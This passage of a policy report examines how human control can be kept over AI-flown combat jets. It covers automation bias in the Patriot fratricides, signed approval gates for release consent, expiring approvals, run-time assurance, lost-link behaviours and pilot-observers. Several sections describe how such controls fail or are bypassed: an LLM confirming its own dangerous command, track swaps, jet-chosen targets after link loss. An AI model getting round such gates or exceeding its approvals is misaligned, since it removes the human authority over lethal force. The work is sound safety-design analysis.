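During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe, and partly to an organisational practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

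The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing the two airmen aboard.

A minute is longer than the 35 seconds in the table above, so lack of time was probably not the only problem. The crew believed a missile was coming at them and had no independent evidence that it was an aircraft. The inquiry found that they were fully trained, but that the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Their training had focused on recognising general kinds of threat rather than spotting false alarms. It would be unfair to blame such a crew for decisions over which they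 had so little control.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer with the authority to stop an attack ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare for a possible shot. The officer did not realise that this order would start an attack, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

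People misunderstood the target in the first case and their own system in the second. A CCA supervisor could make either mistake. For example, they might raise a jet's autonomy to help it manoeuvre without realising that this also lets it choose targets.

The comparison isn't exact, because Patriot crews had to defend themselves against fast missiles, whereas a CCA could sometimes turn away and look again. A modern jet could also combine readings from more sensors. But better sensors would not fix training that teaches people to trust the system and not when to doubt it.

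### What improves supervision

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita examine Army and Navy air defence accidents alongside cases involving cars and airliners. They argue that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and better procedures.

The West Point results support the case for training but do not prove it. Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Comparable members of the public made almost no distinction. But this difference may also reflect how West Point selects its cadets, or the fact that they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. For CCA supervisors, the most useful training would probably include wrong targets that the software presents with high confidence.

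Better interfaces also help, but in another USAARL experiment, displays that revealed more about the automation increased mental workload, and participants understood the situation better with simpler displays. They also kept a better understanding when they chose when a handover happened. A pilot-observer could do this on a planned flight, but not in an emergency.

Air forces can also move the decision earlier. If the supervisor starts checking a target at 100 km and the jet is not allowed to fire until 40 km, the supervisor has 100 seconds for the check instead of 33. But sensors may identify a target less reliably from farther away. Requiring the jet to hold fire until someone has confirmed the target would avoid this problem, though the enemy might then shoot first.

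The Tornado case suggests that waiting can be worthwhile. The British inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew did not know that, and the same delay could have killed them if a real missile had been coming.

People also make fatal mistakes without automation, so they are not a safe standard of comparison. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew close to a pair of US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, looked at them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people. Controllers in a radar aircraft, who were supposed to keep track of friendly flights, did not stop them.

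People can also make things worse by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. To judge whether a supervisor makes a jet safer, an air force would have to count the correct decisions the supervisor overturns as well as the errors they catch.

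## Can human control be built into the aircraft itself?

A supervisor who is distracted or too slow can't stop a bad attack with a veto. Engineers can make control depend less on the supervisor's alertness by building the jet so that it can't fire unless a person has recently approved the shot. In engineering terms, human control is *integral* to an aircraft if, even when something fails, the aircraft can't carry out certain acts without a person or stays inside limits that a person set. A veto sent over a data link isn't integral, because the jet carries on with the attack if the link fails.

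### A weapon circuit that waits for a person

Fighters already have part of such a design. Modern NATO aircraft generally connect to their weapons through an interface called MIL-STD-1760, according to the standards body SAE International. One of its wires carries a signal called *release consent*. LTV Missiles and Electronics Group's *Design Principles and Practices for Implementation of MIL-STD-1760 in Aircraft and Stores* (1987) explains that this signal determines whether the weapon may act on safety-critical commands that arrive separately, over a digital connection. Consent alone doesn't fire the weapon, and the aircraft can withdraw it. A stray command without consent should therefore have no effect.

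Bomb racks have a similar safeguard. A US military standard reproduced by eMilSpec requires the rack's safety interlock to be able to return to its safe position, locking the bomb in place, if the intent to release the bomb ends or the power fails.

Neither safeguard guarantees a human decision. In an uncrewed jet, the same software could switch on the consent signal and then send the firing command. To make a person necessary, engineers would have to put consent out of that software's reach. They could do it like this:

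1. The jet sends the supervisor the target's track and the evidence for its identity.
2. The supervisor approves the attack. The control station puts the target and a time limit into a message, and adds a digital signature that the jet's software can't forge.
3. A small computer on the jet, separate from the AI, checks the signature and the time, and checks that the jet has not already used this approval.
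4. If every check passes, the small computer switches on release consent, and the AI can send the firing command.
5. The small computer switches consent off after the shot, when the time runs out, or when the supervisor withdraws the approval.

This is an illustration. Neither CCA manufacturer appears to have published how its weapon circuit works.

A required approval, such as a signature, ensures human control only if it has to come from a person. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes an interface through which language models can operate drones. When a program requests a dangerous action, such as cutting the motors, the interface returns a plain-language statement of the consequences and a code that soon expires. The program must then repeat the request with the code. This should prevent some accidents, but the same language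 model may both make and confirm the request, so the code alone doesn't prove that a human was involved.

A simulated drone swarm in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) had a similar gate. In 20 runs with authorisation denied, the swarm never reached the release step. In normal runs, it took about 12 seconds to gather matching evidence from its sensors, not counting any time for a human to think.

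A gate can establish that someone approved an attack on a certain track, but not that the track belongs to an enemy or that the supervisor looked at the evidence. It also relies on the jet to keep the right label on each aircraft. If two contacts cross and the tracking software swaps their labels, the jet could use a valid approval to attack the wrong one, so a careful design would cancel the approval whenever the track became ambiguous.

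### Approvals that expire

Supervisors approve an attack based on what they know at the time, and that knowledge becomes outdated. Designers can make an approval expire automatically after a set time, outside a set area, or if the target stops matching its description, so that permission ends unless the supervisor renews it.

The jet needs a reliable clock and position for this to work, but an enemy can interfere with satellite navigation. The gate would have to treat the approval as lapsed once the position became too uncertain, which gives the enemy another way to stop the jet from firing.

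*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to turn rules of engagement and a commander's intent into clauses that a device on the aircraft can check. In its example of a drone flying in mountains, the device blocks any manoeuvre outside the clauses, with or without a link. Commanders could also require several officers to approve certain kinds of attack separately. That would protect against one careless officer, but it would take more time and require more working links. A bigger difficulty is that rules of engagement often depend on judgments, such as whether an aircraft is behaving in a hostile way, which are much harder to write as clauses than a height or a boundary.

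An air force could also install a gate that works perfectly but issue very broad approvals. If a supervisor approves attacks on every fighter of a certain model for the next hour, the gate will enforce the time limit and perhaps the restriction to that model, but the jet will choose the targets.

Misunderstood orders are easier to deal with. In the ground-vehicle example from Hepworth and colleagues, the vehicle repeats its mission, route and main constraints back to the commander before it sets off. A jet could likewise repeat an approval back before acting on it, giving a supervisor who had selected the wrong contact a chance to notice.

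### Abort commands

An abort command can end an approval early, but only if it reaches the jet. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, withdrawing a drone's authority while the link is down has no effect until the link returns. An expiry time limits this delay because the approval then ends without a message.

Stopping an AI-flown aircraft should be easier than ordering it to fire. In the language-model drone interface, an order to land or return home needs no confirmation code, which avoids delaying an emergency recovery. A combat jet would still have to check who sent the order, because an enemy could otherwise send it home with a forged message.

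"Abort" also needs a precise meaning. A supervisor might want the jet to hold fire but keep flying, to break off its attack run, or to go home. Turning off the AI is a poor choice for an aircraft with nobody aboard, unless a simpler system can take over.

### Run-time assurance and the ground-collision system

Run-time assurance, the kind of automatic override behind the X-62A's safety trips, provides a simpler backup. Its monitor can be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, even if they can't verify the software it checks.

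The best-known fielded example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. It works roughly as follows:

1. It finds the aircraft's position by GPS and looks up the surrounding terrain in a database.
2. It repeatedly predicts where the aircraft is going and whether it can still avoid the ground.
3. At the last moment when a recovery is possible, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.
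4. It hands control back to the pilot.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9G over Arizona, less than two years after Auto GCAS entered service. As the aircraft dived, the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

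Flying into the ground had been a major cause of F-16 losses. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, counts 34 such US Air Force accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). That count may be out of date, because *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gave the same numbers.

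Auto GCAS uses no machine learning. Its designers made it act only after a human pilot would have pulled up, so that it would rarely interfere with a mission, and they let pilots override it. These choices probably helped pilots accept it. They also suit ground avoidance, where the limit is fixed and mapped.

A newer method intervenes gradually. Singletary and colleagues tested it on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software keeps calculating what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre immediately, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The smallest margin to any limit during that manoeuvre is called *h*. The software then mixes two commands:

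command = (1 − λ) × what the pilot wants + λ × the backup manoeuvre

where λ = e^(−βh) while h is positive, and λ = 1 once h reaches zero. The constant β sets how early the software steps in. With β = 1, a margin of 3 gives λ ≈ 0.05, so the pilot barely notices. A margin of 0.7 gives λ ≈ 0.5, an even mix. At zero, the backup manoeuvre takes over completely.

A pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the software held the aircraft between them. In a test with a 4G limit, the aircraft exceeded the limit by a fraction of a G because the controls take a moment to respond. The software passed all 14 test points, but only with a human flying, and an AI agent might push against the limits in ways no pilot would think of.

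The same approach could enforce some limits on weapons. A monitor could switch off release consent outside an approved area, near a known air route, or when a target transmits an airliner's identification code. It would have to be more cautious than Auto GCAS, which can wait until the last moment to intervene, because a launch can't be undone.

Installing it before the jets leave the factory would also be best. Taiwan has 139 older F-16s without Auto GCAS. Its air force told the legislature that fitting them takes so long partly because it is hard to make a digital system work in an originally analogue design (Chin, 2026, *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems*). CCAs are digital from the start, but they are already in production.

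### When jamming cuts the link

An uncrewed aircraft usually detects a lost link when regular messages from its supervisor stop arriving. It can then try its other radios. If they fail too, it switches to its lost-link behaviour.

Suppose a supervisor approves an attack on one aircraft, valid for 60 seconds. Jamming cuts the link after 20 seconds, and the jet expects to be in position to fire after 45. Engineers could have programmed it in any of four ways:

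| Lost-link behaviour | Military cost | Human control of the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Loses the shot, the jet's sensors and its remaining missiles for the rest of the fight | High: no attack without a working link |
| Stay but hold fire | Loses the shot; the jet may be shot down while it waits | High, and the supervisor can resume if the link returns |
| Complete the approved attack, then hold fire | Loses only later shots | Fairly high: a person picked the target but can no longer change their mind |
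| Choose a new target | Little immediate cost, but more risk of hitting a friendly or civilian aircraft | Low: only limits set in advance still apply |

Now suppose the supervisor learns at 30 seconds that the target is friendly. The correction can't reach the jet, so a jet that completes the approved attack shoots down the friendly aircraft at 45 seconds, while one that returns or holds fire does no harm.

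The length of the approval limits this danger. With a 60-second approval and a link that fails at 20 seconds, the jet can act on outdated permission for at most 40 seconds. A 30-second approval would cut that to 10 seconds and spare the friendly aircraft, but it would also expire before the jet could get into position against a real enemy. Air forces would have to choose the length for each kind of mission, and a busy air route would justify a much shorter approval than empty ocean.

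In air combat, the best default seems to be for the jet to complete the approved attack and then hold fire, provided that the approval lasts only a short time and the jet has tracked the target without a break. A person has then made the most important decision, and jamming doesn't immediately make the jet useless. Near civilian traffic, it would be better for the jet to hold fire without completing the attack.

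The US Department of Defense's 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform, if it lost communications, from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. That rule would allow the first three behaviours and forbid the fourth. The 2023 version omits it and leaves such cases to its definitions and senior reviews. The Air Force does not appear to have published how its CCAs behave when they lose their link in combat.

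### Will jamming make human approval unaffordable?

The main objection to building in human control is that an enemy can jam the link it depends on, and a jammer costs much less than a squadron of jets. If every shot needs fresh approval, jamming can disarm the whole squadron without hitting anything, while a rival whose jets choose their own targets won't have this problem. On this view, any air force that starts by requiring human approval will drop the requirement once it starts losing.

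The war in Ukraine gives the objection some support. Wood and colleagues report that Ukrainian firms see "last mile" autonomy as critical against Russian jamming. One manufacturer, TAF Drones, sells a module that it says can still target precisely after losing communication. But Wood and colleagues describe such uses as a fallback for when direct control fails, not as an attempt to build fully autonomous weapons. A drone that finishes an attack its operator began is closer to the third behaviour in the table than to the fourth. Designers have responded to jamming by adding autonomy, but they have not had to give up human selection of targets.

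Better radio links are one way to counter jamming. A nearby supervisor has an advantage because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the supervisor is in a fighter 20 km from the AI-flown jet and an equally powerful jammer is 200 km away, the fighter's signal arrives 100 times stronger than the jammer's. The enemy can use a more powerful jammer or bring it closer, but a large transmitter is easy to find and attack.

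Mobility Engineering Technology's *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat*, which presents General Atomics' plans, describes other options for staying in contact. Distant radio jammers can't disrupt laser links. In a long column of aircraft, one outside the jammed area can keep its satellite connection and relay messages for the rest. The jets can also stay silent except for short bursts when they need a decision. General Atomics sells such aircraft, so it has a financial reason to be optimistic. Laser links need a clear line of sight, and the enemy could shoot down a relay aircraft.

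An approval takes little enough data to send in a short burst, but the supporting evidence takes more. Under heavy jamming, a supervisor might receive only a position and a "hostile" label, and could still send a valid approval. The gate would work as designed even though the human had contributed almost nothing to the decision. Designers could prevent this by having the control station block approval until a minimum amount of evidence has arrived.

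Limits set in advance keep a jet within its assigned area and hours without a communications link, but they give humans less precise control than approving each target.

Many missions can also tolerate a missed chance to fire. A jet that scouts ahead, jams enemy radars or acts as a decoy is still useful while it holds fire, and an attack on a bridge can usually wait a day. A ship or crewed aircraft under missile attack usually needs immediate defence. An air force could therefore require fresh approval for most missions, with a narrow exception for defence against missiles, because a missile flying straight at a ship at several times the speed of sound is unlikely to be mistaken for an airliner.

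These replies reduce the disadvantages of human approval but don't remove them, and some air forces may well decide that those that remain are too great. But they would gain less from dropping human approval than the objection assumes, because an enemy that can jam links will often try to jam or deceive sensors at the same time. A jet that starts choosing its own targets when it loses contact may therefore do so just when its information is worst, and in a crowded battle it would shoot down some of its own side's aircraft.

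### Who approved what

After a mistake, investigators need to find out whether the supervisor approved a bad target, the jet misused a good approval, or someone set the limits too loosely. They would need at least:

- the approval, with its time, its limits and the identity of whoever gave it
- what the supervisor's screen showed at that moment
- the sensor data and confidence scores the jet was using
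- every change of autonomy setting, loss of link, abort command and override
- the versions of the software and the AI agent on board.

The second item is easy to leave out, but it matters a great deal to the supervisor, because a record of only the "approve" button press makes any mistake look like theirs. If the record also includes what was on the screen, investigators can see whether the display showed an airliner as a bomber, and for how long.

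The jet and the control station should each keep a record, because the jet may not come back. They need synchronised clocks, or investigators won't be able to tell whether an abort came before or after a launch. Engineers can also link each entry mathematically to the one before it, so that altering an old entry breaks its link to the next one.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires technology and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but it doesn't list what a weapon must record. The Senate's draft defence bill would partly fill that gap. A log may not show why a neural network gave a contact a high score, but engineers can use it to run the same data through the same software again and see what changes the answer.

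### Testing a gate

Testers would try to make the jet fire without a valid approval. They would cut the power, replay an old approval, alter the target in a genuine one, set the clock wrong and jam the link halfway through a message. They would also have to check that valid approvals work, since crews will look for ways around a gate that often blocks legitimate shots.

Trials alone can't show that failures are extremely rare. The 20 denied runs in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. As a rule of thumb, if there are no failures in *n* independent trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* at 95% confidence. To show that a gate fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, all under realistic conditions.

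This is a strong reason to keep the gate small and separate from the AI. Engineers can mathematically analyse every state of a simple device, but not of a large neural network. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems, and cites a published standard with recommendations for doing so. Grosvenor and colleagues find that guidance and research in aviation, space and nuclear power are converging on similar requirements, including an independent check on every consequential action and a human who can override the system. They add that these sources don't yet form a single certification regime.

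Separating the gate from the AI agent also makes updates easier to test. If an air force retrains the agent every week but doesn't change the gate, most of the evidence about the gate remains valid. Testers would still have to confirm that the new software couldn't bypass the gate, but they would have less to check than if the agent had learned the approval rule itself.

A human-approval gate would still have two weaknesses. Every jet of a type would carry the same gate, so one software fault could affect the whole fleet at once. Militaries also like overrides. The bomb-rack standard lets a buyer ask for a way to bypass the safety interlocks if the rack fails to arm. An air force might want a similar bypass for the approval gate in a desperate battle, and the gate's protection would then depend on the rules about who may use the bypass.

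### Could other countries check?

An air force can test its own jets, but a rival cannot verify the results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with nuclear arms control. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the outwardly identical SS-25, and inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. There is no such measurement for AI, and the tools for examining a neural network's internals are not mature enough to settle a dispute between experts, let alone governments.

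A gate is easier to inspect than a neural network, because inspectors could in principle examine its circuits and watch it block a weapon from firing. But they would learn only how that jet behaved that day. Its owner could load different software the next morning without changing the jet's appearance.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building the rules into secure hardware around the AI chips, so that a country could prove which restrictions a weapon was operating under. It leaves difficult questions open, including how to stop a country from swapping in an unrestricted chip when a war starts, and how to let inspectors check the installation without revealing the rest of the weapon. Verification might still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other stopped cooperating. Such hardware could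 also help a government that only wants to be sure its own forces can't use a weapon outside the chain of command.

Until something like this works, countries will have to rely mostly on what Fujimoto and Benz call confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than agreed limits. An air force could publish its lost-link rules, let foreign observers watch a jet hold fire when its link fails, or share logs after an accident. A government that planned to remove the gate in wartime could do all of this too, so these measures are more useful for preventing misunderstandings than for detecting cheating.

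## Would a pilot-observer improve control of a combat aircraft?

With a person aboard an AI-flown aircraft, engineers could wire in a cockpit switch that withholds consent to release a missile until that person presses it. Jamming could not cut this wired connection as it can the radio link to an uncrewed jet. Test aircraft carry a safety pilot because their software is unproven. An air force that trusted the software to fly would have reason to put someone in the cockpit only if that person could command the mission and weapons better from there than from elsewhere.

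### What a person aboard could add

An uncrewed jet can also be safe under jamming if it holds fire when its link fails. With a pilot-observer aboard, the attack can still go ahead, and a person judges each shot on the latest information the aircraft has. Arun Dawson, a doctoral researcher at King's College London, writes that jamming could push designers either to keep a pilot aboard or to build software that fights on alone. A pilot-observer is a compromise between the two.

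Better information is a weaker argument for a pilot-observer. A pilot-observer gets all of the jet's own sensor data, while a remote supervisor gets only what the link can carry. But beyond visual range, much of the information comes from other aircraft and ground radars, and jamming can cut that off too. The pilot-observer can then still refuse to shoot, but may not be able to judge well whether to.

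Delay on the link matters less for an AI-flown jet than for a remotely piloted one. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights with various delays added to their controls. Each fight was scored from −1 (directly in front of the opponent) to 1 (directly behind and pointing at it). In fights that began at high speed, a total delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by about 0.4, enough to turn an even match into a probable defeat. Long-distance links typically add between 0.25 and 1 second each way, so remote control from another continent is poorly suited to dogfighting. In an AI-flown jet, the software aboard does the flying, and an order to attack a particular aircraft can usually arrive a second late without harm. The experiment therefore supports carrying the software on the aircraft, but gives little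 reason to carry a person as well.

A pilot-observer could authorize weapon release without asking anyone, but only if the rules of engagement granted that authority. If an officer on the ground kept it, jamming the radio would block permission to release weapons whether or not anyone was aboard.

The last advantage is that the pilot-observer would have more attention for other tasks. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) quotes DARPA, which expects a single pilot to direct several uncrewed aircraft from a crewed one. That would be easier if software also flew the crewed aircraft, though how much easier depends on how often the pilot-observer has to check the software.

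### What the person costs

A person aboard can be killed or captured, and a rescue attempt puts others at risk. Search and rescue would have been a key part of planning even for the American B-2 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, according to TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities*. Rescuers may have to fly into airspace where one of the world's stealthiest aircraft has just been lost. Much of the value of an uncrewed jet is that a commander can send it ahead to draw fire, and a commander would hesitate to do that with someone aboard.

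The danger also affects the decision to shoot. A supervisor on the ground can wait another 20 seconds at no personal risk, whereas a pilot-observer who suspects a missile is coming has a strong reason to approve first and check afterwards. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 were under that kind of pressure.

Having a pilot on board also limits how hard the aircraft can turn, because fighter pilots can withstand about 9G, and only briefly. In a level turn at 450 knots, a jet pulling 9G flies a circle with a radius of about 610 metres, and at 11G the radius falls to about 500 metres. The tighter turn is useful in a dogfight or when dodging a missile. In Thirtyacre's simulator, the aircraft with the delayed controls could pull up to 11G, while its opponent never exceeded 7.3G, and pilots used the difference to escape bad positions the delay had put them in.

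Dawson's article, in the version that Stuff republished, mentions much larger estimates, which say that pilots reduce a fighter's *kinematic performance* (its ability to manoeuvre, accelerate and stay fast) by as much as 80%. Dawson concedes that the figure may be disputed and doesn't explain how anyone arrived at it. The figure is hard to make sense of. If a jet pulling 9G were using only a fifth of its potential, the same jet without a pilot would pull 45G, a load that air-to-air missiles are built for. A jet that strong would need a much heavier structure. A pilot's body also does little to limit top speed, which depends mainly on the engine and the airframe. Removing the pilot probably gives a moderate gain in turning and saves some weight, and the 80% figure shouldn't influence a decision about whether to have a pilot.

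High acceleration also interferes with supervision, because a pilot-observer who is close to passing out cannot study a target. The aircraft must either manoeuvre gently enough for the pilot-observer to think or fly without their supervision for a while. The problem is harder in formations. Ichaso, writing for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, asks what should happen if AI is controlling some of the aircraft in a flight and their pilots may be unconscious. Control of the whole formation could pass to the AI or to any pilot who is still conscious.

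The financial cost of a pilot-observer comes mostly from training the person rather than equipping the cockpit. A seat needs oxygen, an ejection system and displays, but in its study of aircraft costs the think tank CNAS (2015) assumed that the cost difference between otherwise similar crewed and uncrewed aircraft was small enough to ignore. It expected highly automated aircraft to save money because an air force could buy fewer of them and fly them less, since software doesn't need practice flights to stay proficient. A pilot-observer does need practice flights, at least if they are supposed to be able to take over. An air force would therefore pay for the automation and still pay for much of the training it was meant to replace.

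The price gap between crewed fighters and CCAs exaggerates the cost of a cockpit, because they are different aircraft with different jobs. An F-35A costs around $78 million and the F-47 may cost more than $200 million, while the US Air Force hopes that CCAs will be far cheaper, according to FlightGlobal's *General Atomics YFQ-42A logs first flight in Collaborative Combat Aircraft effort*.

The drawback most relevant to control is that the pilot-observer may become a passenger who approves whatever the software proposes. Ichaso prefers a pilot who flies with AI advice and perhaps lets the AI take over in emergencies. A pilot who is flying has to follow the fight, so they are less likely to be unprepared for a request to shoot. But flying also leaves them less attention for everything else, which is the problem the pilot-observer was supposed to solve.

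### The second seat in today's fighters

Some military aircraft already carry one person to run the mission and another to fly. In the American F-15E, a weapon systems officer operates the sensors and other mission systems, and trains to fly the aircraft only in an emergency. An officer who doubts a target can ask the pilot, who has been in the same fight. Replacing the pilot with software would put one fewer life at risk and save some weight, but it would leave the officer without a colleague who might disagree.

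American stealth fighters have one seat. TWZ's *Two-Seat Variant Of Russia’s Su-57 Felon Fighter Materializes* explains that stealth designers dropped two-seat trainers because of their cost, the need to control radar signature, more automation and better simulators. China and Russia have still both added a second seat to a stealth fighter.

China officially unveiled its two-seat J-20S in November 2024. The manufacturer, AVIC, told the state newspaper Global Times that the aircraft had better situational awareness, electronic disruption and "tactical" command and control than the single-seat version, according to Kadidal's *Two-seat J-20 emerges as potential combat C2 aircraft*. State television said the J-20S could support teaming with uncrewed aircraft. The government has said that someone in the rear seat can fly the jet, according to 19FortyFive.

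Much of the commentary on the second crew member goes further than that. The Chinese analyst Zhang Xuefeng called the extra pilot "one more mission commander", while another, Fu Qianshao, described drone command only as a possible capability of the jet (DefenseMirror's *China Debuts “World’s First” Twin Seater Stealth Jet, J-20S*). Western writers infer a division of labour. Airforce Technology's *China declassifies world first fifth generation stealth fighter variant* has the second person managing drones, sensors and weapons while the first manoeuvres. TWZ's *China’s J-20S Two-Seat Stealth Fighter Poised For Operational Service* also expects drone control, "to varying degrees", but notes that earlier guesses included electronic warfare. These are reasonable inferences, but China does not appear to have published what the person in the back seat is allowed to decide.

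Russia's account of the two-seat Su-57 has changed. In July 2021 an anonymous defence industry source told TASS that the aircraft would control about four heavy Okhotnik drones, but TASS could not get official confirmation. The National Interest's *A New Report on the Su-57's Drone Sidekick Leave More Questions* pointed out that Rostec, the state conglomerate that owns the manufacturer, was at the time describing a two-seat version built mainly to train foreign pilots.

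A two-seat Su-57D finally flew on 19 May 2026. Deputy prime minister Denis Manturov said that, besides ordinary combat, it would serve as a trainer and a command-and-control platform (Jennings, *Russia reveals twin-seat Su-57D combat aircraft*). Days later Sukhoi's chief pilot said it could serve as an airborne command post, giving a commanding officer a direct view of the tactical situation (Army Recognition, *Russia’s New Two-Seat Su-57D Could Redefine Air Superiority Beyond Drone Command*). The head of the design bureau, Mikhail Strelets, has described one pilot flying while the second manages uncrewed aircraft. Air Data News' *Sukhoi plans to test sixth generation technologies with Su-57D* notes that Sukhoi has released no evidence of how far work on this has progressed. The best-documented step is still a 2019 flight of just over half an hour, in which an Okhotnik extended the radar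 coverage of a single-seat Su-57.

The Chinese and Russian designs suggest that their planners think directing other aircraft requires one person's full attention. But they have a second person fly the aircraft, and neither country has announced a version in which software replaces the pilot in the front seat.

### The B-21 and its second pilot

In August 2025 General Thomas Bussiere, then in charge of the US Air Force's bomber fleet, recommended that the new B-21 stealth bomber carry one pilot and one weapon systems officer. He argued in a memo that the crew would need a mix of skills, including sensor management, electronic warfare and real-time battle management. TWZ inferred that the aircraft must be highly automated if the service would consider flying its long missions with a single pilot. Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Reviews B-21 Crew Structure for Long Missions and Advanced Automation*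 likewise argues that such a crew only makes sense if software does much of the routine flying.

The service decided otherwise in July 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement* assigns two pilots to the B-21, citing only a "careful analysis" of the aircraft's capabilities. The Air Force will send some weapon systems officers to pilot training to keep their tactical experience. Bussiere's successor, General Stephen Davis, had earlier said that the Air Force chose two pilots for the older B-2 partly because the aircraft were so expensive and so few (Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot*).

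The two pilots of an aircraft don't both have to fly it. On the B-2, one is a mission commander who handles the weapons and countermeasures and can also fly the aircraft (Stars and Stripes, 2026). If software did the other pilot's job, the mission commander would fully fit the role of pilot-observer. A weapon systems officer, who isn't a qualified pilot, would fit it less well.

The B-21 might also fly with nobody aboard. A 2015 US Department of Defense report lists "capable of manned and unmanned operations" among the requirements. Trevithick says that this capability, or the ability to add it quickly, was at least a stated desire, and that the current plan is unclear. According to TWZ, fully uncrewed sorties still look aspirational, partly because of the risk of losing an aircraft full of secret technology. An optionally crewed aircraft also has to carry the weight of its cockpit even when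 nobody is aboard, and its uncrewed flights need the same approval gate and lost-link behaviour as a CCA's.

### The next crewed fighters

People have been announcing the end of the crewed fighter since at least 1957. In 2015, US Navy Secretary Ray Mabus said the F-35 would almost certainly be the last crewed fighter the Navy bought. More recently, Rear Admiral Michael Donnelly said much the same about the Navy's next jet.

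The Air Force also wavered, pausing the crewed part of its next-generation programme in July 2024 (Brown et al., 2025, *Ready, Fire, Aim*) and then announcing the crewed F-47 in March 2025. Britain, Italy and Japan want their joint fighter by 2035 and awarded a £4.6 billion design contract for it in July 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *Next-generation fighter design work funded under trinational program*). The fighter should stay in service beyond 2070 and will use AI in its command and communications system, according to Airforce Technology's *Edgewing wins £686m contract for design and development of GCAP*.

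After the Franco-German project collapsed, France began planning a national fighter that would fly conventional missions from 2040 and carry a nuclear missile by 2050 (UA.News' *France to develop Rafale successor independently after FCAS closure*). Germany expects to decide on its own plan in early 2027. It could ask to join the British, Italian and Japanese project or back a fighter led by Airbus (UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes*).

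None of these governments appears to have announced a fighter in which software normally flies and the person aboard commands. But an aircraft in service from 2035 until after 2070 will receive decades of software updates, and each could automate a little more of the flying. Its pilot could become a pilot-observer without anyone deciding to create that role. If so, the cockpit and weapon wiring that engineers are designing now will largely determine whether the role is useful.

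### Five conditions

A pilot-observer would need at least the following to have real control over an attack:

1. **Authority.** The rules of engagement name this person as someone who can refuse or stop an attack, including one ordered from the ground. A refusal made in good faith must not end their career.
2. **Information.** They can see why the software thinks the target is hostile, and they have at least one source of evidence that doesn't depend on the software's label.
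3. **Time.** The aircraft can't fire until they have had long enough to check, and it doesn't pull hard turns while they do.
4. **Training.** They regularly practise on wrong targets that the software presents with confidence, and fly by hand often enough to be able to take over.
5. **A working override.** They can stop the weapon separately from the flying. Consent lapses if they let go of the switch, so an unconscious person can't approve anything.

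Under the fifth condition, which addresses Ichaso's question about an unconscious pilot, the software may fly the aircraft out of danger but may not shoot. This could lose some fights. An air force that finds that unacceptable should admit that it wants an autonomous weapon system that can fire without a decision from the person aboard.

Failing any one of these would make the role nominal. For example, a pilot-observer with excellent displays and a switch that works perfectly has no control over an attack if they get only two seconds to decide.

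### The list applied to a B-21

Suppose the US Air Force let software fly a B-21 to bomb a bunker, and one of the two pilots served as pilot-observer, in charge of the weapons. The Air Force has published little about the B-21's cockpit.

*Authority* looks achievable, because the B-2 already has a mission commander who handles the weapons. But planners would have chosen the target days earlier, so the rules would have to let the pilot-observer call off the attack because of something seen on the way.

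How much *information* the pilot-observer has depends on the target. For a fixed target such as a bunker, they can compare the bomber's own sensor picture with images from before the flight, and they might notice if buses are now parked outside. They can't make that comparison for a mobile missile launcher that the software has found by itself.

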